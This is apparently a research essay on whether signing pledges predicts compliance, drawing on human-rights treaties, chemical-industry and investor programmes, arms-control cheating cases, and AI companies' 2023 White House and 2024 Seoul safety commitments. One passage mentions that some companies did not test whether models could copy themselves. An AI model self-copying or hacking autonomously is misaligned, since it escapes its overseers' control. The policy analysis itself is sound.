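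Hathaway suggests that a government earns praise as soon as it ratifies, while few outsiders monitor what it does next. It can then point to its ratification when critics ask for real changes. Under Article VIII, by contrast, a government had to change its policy first. If a treaty mainly attracts governments that need the praise, selection can make signatories less likely to comply than non-signatories. In the invented example, suppose ten of the 60 willing parties sign and 30 of the 40 unwilling ones do. Then 25% of signatories comply, compared with 83% of non-signatories.

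Hathaway's scores for torture came from reports by human rights monitors, who may have become stricter over time. In *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved over Time* (2014), Christopher Fariss argued that monitors now look harder for abuse and count more acts as abuse, so a government that behaves the same as it did in 1980 gets a worse score. After he adjusted for this, ratifying the Convention Against Torture was associated with better treatment, which reversed the sign of a widely cited result. Anyone comparing companies' safety records across years has the same problem, because evaluators are likely to find more faults as their methods improve.

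### Which treaties worked?

Steven Hoffman and colleagues examined the effects of many treaties in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022). In an account for Democracy Without Borders, Hoffman describes a ten-year project in which his team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured treaties' effects. The team then combined the results of the 82 studies with the strongest methods.

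Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while those in other fields mostly did not. The team compared features that negotiators can choose when they design a treaty, and only enforcement mechanisms showed potential to make treaties in the other fields more effective. Poirier and Hoffman's brief for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, therefore recommends enforcement as a way to improve environmental and other agreements.

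Hoffman's team measured effectiveness, not compliance, so the results are compatible with the managerial school's observation that most states comply. They do weaken the school's case against enforcement. They also suggest that Article VIII, as a finance treaty, belongs to the group of treaties that has worked best, so its record may be too optimistic a guide to AI agreements.

The finding about enforcement also has a selection problem, because governments may accept penalties mainly where they already expect to comply. Adding the same penalties to a treaty among reluctant governments might deter some of them from joining, or the penalties might never be used. Trade treaties also differ from a treaty on torture in that each party can easily retaliate by raising its own tariffs.

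### Chemical companies and investors

Voluntary industry programmes are closer to AI pledges, because companies join them to protect their reputations and often to head off regulation. After a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical industry's main trade association set up Responsible Care. Members had to adopt codes of practice on pollution, safety and other matters, but the association had no explicit penalties for those that ignored the codes.

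Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the US government's register of toxic emissions to follow thousands of chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type. Members did not improve faster than non-members after the programme began, and by some measures they improved more slowly.

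*Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, reached a harsher conclusion with data up to 2001. It estimated that plants owned by members raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to statistically similar plants owned by non-members. Members shared in the programme's good reputation whether or not they cut pollution, and they may have faced less outside pressure as a result.

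The lack of penalties may also have affected which companies joined. *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash, 2003) compared four trade-association programmes. It found that Responsible Care tended to attract the more polluting companies in its industry, while a forestry programme that could expel members for breaking its rules tended to attract the less polluting ones, as the theory of costly signals would predict.

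The Principles for Responsible Investment, launched with United Nations support in 2006, are a similar programme for investors. Signatories make several promises, including to take environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues into account when they invest. *Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?* (2022), by Rajna Gibson Brandon and colleagues, found that signatories outside the United States held shares in companies with better ESG ratings than other investors did. American signatories' holdings were rated no better than those of other American investors, and were rated worse if the signatories had recently performed badly, served mainly retail clients and had joined late.

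An investor that has been losing clients has a reason to sign regardless of what it plans to do. In *Analyzing Active Fund Managers' Commitment to ESG* (2023), Soohun Kim and Aaron Yoon found that actively managed American funds attracted a lot of new money after signing, but their average ESG scores did not improve.

The same pledge was therefore informative in one group of signatories but not in another, so its wording cannot explain the difference. Gibson Brandon and colleagues point to commercial motives, uncertainty about American investors' legal duties to clients, and a less developed market for responsible investment. A likelihood ratio estimated from one country's signatories may therefore be wrong for another's, and one estimated from early signatories may be wrong for late ones. Selection may also partly explain Wang and colleagues' finding that the first companies to sign the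 White House pledges scored higher than later ones.

### Climate promises with and without a check

Corporate climate promises let researchers compare a general intention with one that an outsider has reviewed. Under the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), a company can first announce that it will set an emissions target, then submit the target for SBTi to check against international climate goals. By the end of 2025, SBTi (2026) counted 12,353 companies with either a validated target or a commitment to set one, and 2,589 of these had only the commitment. According to ESG Dive, that share has fallen from 40% in 2023 to 21%.

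The Logic's *Several Canadian firms flagged for missing climate targets* reported that SBTi had also removed nearly 300 firms from its list of companies committed to net-zero emissions because they had failed to align their plans with the Paris Agreement. Removal doesn't directly cost a company money, but it makes an abandoned promise public.

A 2026 study by Canadian scholars compared eight corporate climate strategies. According to G&A (2026), a consultancy that helps companies set SBTi targets, setting a validated target was the only strategy associated with lower operational emissions. The association grew stronger the longer a company had held its target.

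This could mean that validated targets cause companies to cut emissions and that the cuts accumulate. It could equally mean that the companies keenest to cut emissions sought validation first. It could also be chance, because testing eight ineffective strategies at the usual 5% threshold will make at least one appear to work about a third of the time. The growing association over time makes chance less likely, but it doesn't show whether validation changed companies' behavior or the keenest companies sought it first. To find out, researchers would need to compare companies that had similar emissions trends before validation, as Simmons and Hopkins did with countries' restrictions.

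The result may also depend on how companies count emissions. Operational emissions usually include those from purchased electricity, which can be calculated from the local grid's average emissions or by a method that gives companies credit for buying renewable power through contracts and certificates. *Emission Impossible* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reported that median electricity emissions at S&P 500 companies fell by about 39% from 2021 to 2025 under the local-grid method and by about 59% under the contract method. A company can therefore lower its reported emissions partly by changing its contracts. Operational emissions also exclude those of suppliers and customers. Of the same companies, 82% disclosed these emissions, but only 33% had an explicit target for reducing them.

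Announcing a climate target is now so common that it distinguishes few companies. According to the forum, 84% of S&P 500 companies disclose them. The NewClimate Institute, which assesses corporate climate plans, argues that even 2030 targets are a poor guide to a company's strategy unless the company has a clear plan for meeting them. In a poll the forum reported, 55% of executives named cost, return on investment or competition for capital as a likely reason to change or delay their targets.

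### What separated the informative programmes

| Programme | Check before joining | Consequence of breaking the promise | Did joining predict better conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF Article VIII | The Fund usually expected restrictions to be gone | Mainly loss of reputation with investors | Yes, strongly |
| Human rights treaties | None | Usually little | Weakly, and results depend on the measure |
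| Responsible Care in the 1990s | None on emissions | No explicit penalty | No |
| Principles for Responsible Investment | Little | Little | Outside the United States, but not within it |
| Validated climate targets | An outside body reviews the target | Possible public removal from a list | Yes, in one study |

Joining was most informative where an applicant had to do something difficult first. A government that wanted to keep its payment restrictions could not easily accept Article VIII, whereas a fund could sign the investment principles without selling any shares. SBTi's check is easier to pass than the IMF's because it examines a plan rather than past conduct, but it may still deter companies that have no plan.

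Penalties seem to matter partly because they affect who joins. The forestry programme could expel members and attracted cleaner companies, while Responsible Care had no such threat and attracted dirtier ones. Formal penalties are not always necessary. The IMF rarely used its own, but it published data on each member's restrictions, so investors could see a violation and move their money.

Joining was least informative where signatories benefited immediately. Funds gained clients and governments gained praise before anyone had observed their conduct. AI companies that sign a pledge at a public ceremony are in a similar position, because they receive favourable coverage before their first test report is due.

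Five programmes are too few to show which of these features matters most, especially since several tend to occur together. The entry check is the easiest to add to a voluntary pledge. A government could, for instance, require a developer to complete one outside evaluation before listing it as a signatory. In the invented example, suppose the requirement deterred eight of the ten unwilling signatories and ten of the 50 willing ones, perhaps because small companies could not afford the evaluation. Of the remaining 42 signatories, 40 (95%) would comply, even though the evaluation had not changed anyone's later conduct. But 20 of the 58 parties outside would also comply, so staying out would be weaker evidence of bad intentions than before.

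## When did arms control signatories act against their statements?

Individual cases can show how a government breaks its word and how long it can keep the breach secret, which averages across many treaties don't. Several arms control cases are well documented because defectors, inspectors and new governments later revealed what had happened. In some, observers trusted a government that was cheating. In others, they suspected a government of keeping weapons it no longer had, and in Iraq that mistake helped start a war.

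### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it on 10 April 1972, and it entered into force in March 1975. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, reports that the Soviet Central Committee had approved a massive expansion of the country's biological weapons programme at the end of 1971. The leadership had therefore decided to cheat before it signed, so time inconsistency cannot explain the breach.

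The early signs were mixed. The Soviet Union opposed a British proposal for the treaty until 1971, and an observer could have taken its change of position for goodwill. But the final text, which it negotiated with the United States, left out the British draft's provisions for on-site verification and its ban on research, so a state that planned to cheat gave up almost nothing by signing. The United States had sent a stronger signal by ending its offensive programme in 1969 and then destroying its stocks. But until mid-1971, American agencies also used a double agent to tell Moscow, falsely, that a secret American programme was continuing. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials that the deception did not influence the Soviet decision to violate the treaty.

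The Soviet programme grew to 40 to 50 facilities, some of them in a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax from a military facility in Sverdlovsk killed at least 64 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible.

Stronger evidence came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the programme he described was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Moscow about it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, although Leitenberg cites Politburo documents showing that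 he knew about it. Russia admitted the violation in 1992, twenty years after the Soviet Union signed the convention.

President Boris Yeltsin then promised to abolish the programme and dismiss the officials who ran it. The Los Angeles Times (1992) quoted an American official who said that Washington was "convinced" of his sincerity about full compliance. According to Leitenberg, Yeltsin neither abolished the programme nor dismissed the officials. Russian negotiators stalled talks on access to the military laboratories until the talks ended in 1996, and the laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014. Yeltsin may have been sincere, but that was weak evidence that Russia would comply because the officials who ran the programme wanted to continue it.

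Biological weapons are easy to hide partly because the same equipment can make vaccines. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview* notes that any country with a large pharmaceutical industry has facilities and expertise it could turn to weapons. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that arms agreements are hardest to reach when outsiders cannot easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and the civilian economy depends on it. Advanced AI has both features. A model that finds security flaws can help defenders or attackers, and a data centre running it looks the same from outside whichever group is using it.

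### The nuclear test moratorium

In 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each agreed to stop nuclear tests while they negotiated a permanent ban. They signed no treaty and accepted no inspections. The Soviet Union tested twice in early November 1958, after the talks had opened, and then stopped for almost three years. On 1 September 1961 it began a two-month series of more than 40 tests.

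Moscow had announced at the end of August that it would resume testing, and other countries could detect the explosions, so no defector was needed to reveal them. It had hidden only the preparations. *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament* records an American official's estimate that the Soviet Union had been arranging the logistics since the spring of 1961 and had worked vigorously on weapon designs since 1958. Designing weapons did not violate a promise not to explode them, and an observer who checked only for explosions would have seen compliance until the tests resumed.

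President Kennedy said that the Soviet Union had "callously" broken its moratorium. The Soviet Union argued that it had promised not to test only as long as the Western powers did not, and France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first weapon in February 1960. President Eisenhower had also announced in December 1959 that the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would give notice first. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that the American military was urging Kennedy to resume tests, while Kennedy and his secretary of state had misgivings.

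The United States also abandoned a pledge after the Soviet tests. Kennedy had promised not to resume atmospheric testing, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, but he authorised it in March 1962 in a speech that appears in The White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962). He also promised "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He argued that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for a test that might never take place, so an uninspected pause favoured whichever side prepared in secret. The treaty the three countries signed in 1963 had no on-site inspections, but it banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect with its own equipment.

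### North Korea

On 31 December 1991, North and South Korea signed a declaration that took effect the following February. According to *Chronology of U.S.-North Korean Nuclear and Missile Diplomacy*, they promised not to make or possess nuclear weapons, not to have facilities for reprocessing plutonium or enriching uranium, and to allow mutual inspections. In January 1992, North Korea also agreed to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), more than six years after it signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

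The declaration required North and South Korea to agree on sites for mutual inspection. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Joint Declaration of South and North Korea on the Denuclearization*, the commission responsible could not agree on an inspection regime and stalled in 1993. Meanwhile, IAEA inspectors found evidence that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. After they asked to inspect two more sites, North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it suspended its withdrawal three months later.

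The United States and North Korea tried again with the Agreed Framework of October 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium reactors in exchange for fuel oil and two reactors of a type less suited to making weapons. American officials knew North Korea might cheat, and soon after the signing three of them told Congress that secret nuclear activity would end American obligations under the deal (Congressional Research Service, 2002).

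IAEA inspectors stayed at the frozen plutonium sites for eight years. In October 2002, the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. North Korea later denied the admission, according to the Arms Control Association, whose *North Korea Chronology* records that the consortium supplying the oil suspended deliveries in November. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. In 2010 it showed a visiting American scientist an enrichment plant, which confirmed that it could enrich uranium but did not show how far it had progressed by 2002.

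The wording mattered here too, because the Agreed Framework froze plutonium facilities and dealt with enrichment only indirectly. The Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book* explains that North Korea had pledged to "consistently take steps" to carry out the earlier declaration, which did ban enrichment plants. The book also quotes President George W. Bush as saying in 2003 that the United States had honoured its side of the agreement and North Korea had not. But the first of the two promised reactors, due in 2003, was far behind schedule, and relations between the countries were still far from normal. North Korea could reasonably complain about slow American performance, although that would not explain why it kept the enrichment programme secret.

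### Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack in Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. The United States had threatened air strikes, so an observer could infer little about Syria's intentions from its decision to join. Syria's next steps looked more promising. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*, and an international operation destroyed them. Inspectors also confirmed that Syria had destroyed all 27 production facilities it had declared.

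Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) doubted almost from the start that Syria's declaration was complete. From 2014 onwards they identified 26 unresolved issues and settled only seven, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). By October 2024, Syria had amended its declaration 20 times, the Syrian Network for Human Rights reports. Syrian forces attacked the town of Khan Shaykhun with sarin in 2017. In 2020 the OPCW's governing council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons. Syria did none of what the council had asked, and in 2021 the treaty's members suspended several of Syria's rights.

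The physical evidence came after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. In May 2026, with the new government's help, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used in Ghouta. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW has information about more than 100 others that may have been part of the programme. *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that Britain called the find proof of deception at the UN Security Council, while Russia's delegate accused the OPCW of assigning blame too quickly and said the organisation had "long ago compromised itself".

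The new Syrian government's cooperation doesn't guarantee a full account. By January 2026, 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from one site, and Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Arms Control Today that he did not expect the declaration ever to be completely accurate. In August 2026, OPCW inspectors supervised the destruction of 42 of the bombs.

Syria's early surrender of 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons removed most of a dangerous arsenal, but it was a misleading sign of compliance. The treaty required Syria to declare and destroy everything, and the unresolved discrepancies in its declaration were better evidence of whether it had done so than the amount it gave up.

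### Iraq and South Africa

After its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had to declare its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, give up its nuclear programme, and let UN inspectors check, under the terms of the ceasefire. At first it hid a great deal. According to the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*, a summary of research by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, Iraq secretly destroyed its weapons in the summer of 1991 and soon disbanded the programmes.

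Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Husayn Kamil, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in August 1995. Iraq then admitted that it had hidden missiles, but said it had destroyed them by late 1991. The UN could not confirm this and demanded more intrusive inspections. Saddam ordered officials to cooperate fully, but they kept acting as if they had something to hide.

Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues that Iraq's government faced a dilemma, because both new admissions and continued denial made other countries less likely to lift sanctions. Saddam also had trouble controlling the officials who dealt with the inspectors. According to RFE/RL, investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion found that he was also vague because he wanted Iran to believe he might still have the weapons. They found that many of his senior officers were unsure whether he had them until late 2002.

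American analysts took the evasiveness as a sign that Iraq still had weapons. A 2006 CIA review, quoted by the National Security Archive, faulted them for not looking at events from the standpoint of "a paranoid dictatorship". According to Time's summary of the CIA's explanation, analysts believed that because Saddam had lied before, he was still lying.

The mistake was partly to compare Iraq with governments that had never had weapons. To use invented figures, suppose that 90% of governments with hidden weapons obstruct inspectors, while only 10% of those that never had any do. Obstruction then has a likelihood ratio of nine. But Iraq had certainly had weapons, so the alternative was that it had cheated and later disarmed. If 75% of governments in that position also obstruct inspectors, because they fear punishment for old lies or want to frighten a neighbour, the ratio is only 1.2. The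 strength of the evidence therefore depends on which alternative is being considered.

The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. In October 2004, the head of the weapons search told the Senate that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles and ended its nuclear programme after the 1991 war, according to Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*. His team, the Iraq Survey Group, concluded in *Regime Strategic Intent* that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons capability once sanctions ended. The team found no written plan and relied heavily on interviews with prisoners who feared prosecution. If the team was right, the pessimists were right about Saddam's long-term intentions but wrong about the weapons he had.

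South Africa also disarmed before outsiders could confirm it. It had built six nuclear weapons in the 1970s and 1980s while calling its programme peaceful. President F. W. de Klerk ordered officials to dismantle them, and South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. It declared its nuclear material to the IAEA but did not mention the weapons. Inspectors' estimates of how much enriched uranium it could have produced did not match the declaration, and some outsiders suspected a hidden stock.

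De Klerk disclosed South Africa's nuclear arsenal to parliament in March 1993, about 20 months after the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He let inspectors visit any site and interview staff. Using the enrichment plant's operating records, the inspectors concluded that the declared amounts were plausible, and they found no sign that any weapons remained. Iraq had much more trouble proving that it had no weapons left, because it had destroyed weapons in secret without keeping proper records and had spent years obstructing the inspectors it needed to convince.

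Inspectors found gaps in the initial declarations of North Korea, Syria, Iraq and South Africa, and all four governments had hidden something. The gaps were good evidence that a declaration was false but much weaker evidence that the government still had weapons, because Iraq and South Africa were by then concealing past activities.

### The INF Treaty

In December 1987, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991, the two countries had eliminated 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet, and each had sent inspectors to watch the other eliminate its missiles. Some American conservatives had expected the Soviet Union to cheat.

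Gorbachev was keeping a promise to destroy missiles in the same years that he was lying about biological weapons. Anyone who predicted his conduct on biological weapons from his conduct on missiles, or from the unilateral troop cuts he announced in 1988, would have been badly wrong. He had inherited the biological programme, and Soviet military officials habitually lied to him about it, so his own wishes may not explain the whole difference. The missile treaty also gave the other side a right to inspect, unlike the biological convention.

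The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as its text specified. In October 2007, President Vladimir Putin told American officials that Russia would find it difficult to stay in the treaty while countries near it developed such missiles. According to the United States, Russia began testing a banned cruise missile the following year. The United States made the accusation public in 2014 and left the treaty in August 2019. Russia denied the violation and said the missile's range was under 500 kilometres. NATO allies supported the American finding, but most of the evidence is secret.

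Pessimists were wrong about the first twenty years or so but, according to the United States, right about what came later. The Soviet leaders who signed the treaty had wanted to end an expensive contest in Europe. Their Russian successors faced missiles from China and other countries that the treaty did not limit. Putin's complaint did not commit Russia to anything, but it was a better guide to what followed than Russia's later assurances, because a government that intends to stay in a treaty has less reason to say it might leave.

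### The Iran nuclear deal

The July 2015 nuclear deal with Iran ended because the government changed in the United States. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below weapons grade, and to keep at most 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. In return, the United States, five other powers and the European Union agreed to lift sanctions. By January 2016 Iran had shipped about eleven tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia, removed roughly two-thirds of its centrifuges and filled the core of one reactor with concrete. These steps would have set back a government that planned to break the deal at once.

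IAEA inspectors reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits, apart from two small excesses of heavy water in 2016. Iran had not been fully honest about its earlier nuclear work. The IAEA concluded in December 2015 that this included organised work relevant to a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003, which Iran denied. However, the deal's limits applied to later conduct. Donald Trump's administration certified Iran's compliance to Congress twice in 2017, but Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions.

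Iran stayed within the main limits for about another year. It exceeded the uranium limit in July 2019, and by April 2021 it was enriching to 60%. While the United States stayed in the deal, an observer could have forecast Iran's conduct quite well from inspectors' reports, but would have needed to study American politics to forecast whether the deal would last.

In March 2015, before the Iran nuclear deal was concluded, 47 Republican senators publicly warned Iran's leaders that a future president could revoke such an agreement. American negotiators could promise only what the Obama administration would do, and the deal had no binding mechanism to stop a successor from leaving.

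### Comparing the cases

| Case and year of promise | Early conduct | Later conduct | How outsiders learned | Time from promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958 | Two Soviet tests, then almost three years without any | The Soviet Union resumed testing | Open announcement and detectable explosions | Just under 3 years, with no delay in discovery |
| Soviet biological weapons, 1972 | Signed a treaty without inspections | Large secret programme | A defector, then Russian admission | 17 years to the defection, 20 to the admission |
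| INF Treaty, 1987 | Both sides destroyed missiles under inspection | Alleged Russian violation, then American withdrawal | American intelligence, which Russia disputes | 26 years to the public accusation |
| Iraq, 1991 | Hid weapons, then destroyed them secretly | No stockpiles, but a wish to rebuild | Invasion and search | 13 years |
| South Africa, 1991 | Declared its material but not its past weapons | Remained disarmed | The president's statement, then inspection | 20 months |
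| North Korea, 1991 and 1994 | Mutual inspections stalled; later a monitored plutonium freeze | Secret enrichment, then nuclear tests | American accusation and a disputed admission | 11 years from the declaration, 8 from the framework |
| Syria, 2013 | Gave up 1,300 tonnes but left gaps in its declaration | Kept and used chemical weapons | Inspectors' doubts, then a new government | About 1 year to the doubts, over 12 to the hidden munitions |
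| Iran deal, 2015 | Reduced its capacity under inspection | The United States left, then Iran exceeded the limits | Both governments acted openly | Under 3 years to the American withdrawal |

This table cannot provide a base rate for cheating. Historians study these cases because something dramatic happened in them, and a list of treaties that governments kept without incident would be much longer. Syria, for example, is one of 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, most of which have never faced a serious accusation. The table also leaves out undiscovered violations. The first omission makes cheating look more common than it is, the second makes it look less common, and we can't tell from these cases which bias is larger.

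The delays are also uncertain, because the table includes only breaches that have been exposed. Outsiders learned the truth about Syria and Iraq after their governments had fallen, and Russia admitted the Soviet programme only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. A government that stays in power and has no senior defectors might keep a similar secret for much longer than 20 years.

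## Did AI companies keep their pledges to governments?

AI companies began making safety pledges to governments in 2023, and no defector or change of government has yet exposed their internal records. Researchers and campaigners have therefore judged compliance mainly from what the companies publish. The companies with the most capable models have a better record than the others so far, but it is hard to tell how much of that is due to their pledges.

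### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments at the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect, but nobody set up a way to monitor compliance.

Wang and colleagues gave each company one point for every indicator, out of 30, that it had met according to its own public documents up to the end of 2024. The 16 companies earned 53% of the points on average (52% according to the published abstract). OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%.

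| Commitment | What companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Content provenance | Mark AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | Describe models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Societal risks | Study harms such as bias, and protect privacy and children | 55% |
| Information sharing | Exchange information about dangers with companies and governments | 53% |
| Red-teaming | Have people attack models to find their flaws | 35% |
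| Society's greatest challenges | Support work on problems such as climate change and cancer | 35% |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | Guard unreleased weights against theft | 17% |

Content provenance ranked highest partly because half the companies made no models that generate audio or images, and so met that commitment without doing anything. In public reporting, all 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps sell them, but only five published safety evaluation results. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement to give the government nonpublic information.

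The commitment on model weights shows how the scoring worked. It asks companies to keep weights in a secure environment, limit access to employees who need it, and run a programme to detect insider threats, so each company could earn three points. Anthropic earned two, for secure storage and its insider programme. OpenAI and Microsoft also earned two each, by describing a secure research environment and controls on access. Amazon and Google earned one each. That makes 8 points out of a possible 48, or 17%, with 11 companies at zero. (The paper is inconsistent about Palantir, which has zero in the text and full marks in a chart. Full marks would raise the average to 23% and leave ten companies at zero.)

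Several of those zeros are poor evidence of carelessness. Some signatories largely did not develop models, and Meta released the weights of its main models, so it had fewer weights to protect. Others may have had good security without disclosing it. But each of the three points went to at least one company, so Wang and colleagues infer that the rest could disclose more without helping thieves.

The companies sometimes judged themselves more generously than Wang and colleagues did. Meta claimed to have kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce pointed to its rewards programme for people who find security flaws, but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

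### Why the early signers scored higher

Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of advanced AI, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

These two gaps are largely the same gap, because every July signatory except Inflection had joined the Forum by the end of 2024. Inflection is therefore the only case where early signing can be separated from membership, and it scored 37%, below the September average. One company is very little evidence, though, and Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024.

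Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Those companies may have been more sincere, but there are more ordinary explanations. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are large enough to pay people to write safety reports. Forum members build general-purpose models, the main subject of the commitments, while Adobe and Salesforce mostly sell software with AI in it. Companies that publish research also tend to have more documents for a scorer to find.

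Membership in the Forum also earned a point, because one indicator is whether a company belongs to a forum that shares information about risks. All six members got that point, compared with one of the ten other companies, which accounts for about 3 points of the 34-percentage-point gap between the groups. The Forum also publishes guidance on putting such commitments into practice.

The study doesn't measure what companies would have done without the pledge. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before it promised public reporting, so at least some of its score reflects things it had already done. The scores also don't account for how much of the pledge applied to each company. The July text covered only models more powerful than those already on the market, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, while the September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's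 own best. Wang and colleagues scored each company's main model at the end of 2024, whichever version the company had signed. A July signatory whose models never surpassed those on the market in 2023 could argue that much of the pledge never applied to it.

An earlier assessment was more favourable about compliance, though not about quality. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first signings, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. The promise to reward outsiders for finding flaws was so vague that a programme could exclude many problems with models and still arguably comply, and he said that OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models altogether. Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI full marks on this commitment.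 OpenAI may have improved between the two assessments, or they may have used different standards.

Stein-Perlman also said that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a risk named in the commitments. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking abilities, which could be a precursor to self-copying. That may be a sensible way to test for the danger, but it does not quite match the wording of the commitments.

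### The White House commitments since 2024

President Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but this did not undo the companies' commitments. No one appears to have repeated the full scoring exercise since. The closest substitute is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that had seven experts grade nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. The index uses different criteria, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind again took the top three places, with grades of C+, C and C.

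Since the study, companies have acted on one of their promises, to share information. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced an agreement under which Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other members would tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 it said that members had shared such information, but not which firms had done so or what kinds of incident were involved, so its statement is the only evidence outsiders have. Sharing with governments looks less settled. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any external body of serious incidents.

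The institute's reviewers concluded that stated commitments were an unreliable guide to safety practice, citing a gap between reassuring public messages and commercial conduct at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. This judgement rests on the panel's own standard of adequate safety, so a company could fully keep a modest promise and still get a poor grade.

### The Seoul deadline

The next major pledge came in May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), required each company to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

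Each signatory promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and to explain how it would keep risks below them and what it would do if a model reached one. In the most extreme case, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Companies could change their approach as the science developed, as long as they publicly explained why.

Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025 (MLex, 2025), three days before the deadline. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists what the 20 signatories later published.

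| What the company published | Original signatories | Joined in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A framework before signing | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Magic |
| A framework after signing and by the summit | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI (a draft) | None |
| A framework after the summit | None | Nvidia |
| A different kind of document | IBM, Samsung | None |
| No framework | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

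Ten of the original 16 signatories (63%) had published a framework by the Paris summit, but three of those ten already had one before they signed. OpenAI (2025), for example, cited a framework from December 2023 when it reported on its progress just before the summit. Of the 13 companies that had no framework when they signed, seven (54%) published one in time.

Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published in the last days before the summit or as it opened. The timing suggests that the deadline affected when they published, and perhaps whether they did. This is better evidence of a causal effect than anything in the White House study, because several companies would be unlikely to finish the same task in the same week without a deadline.

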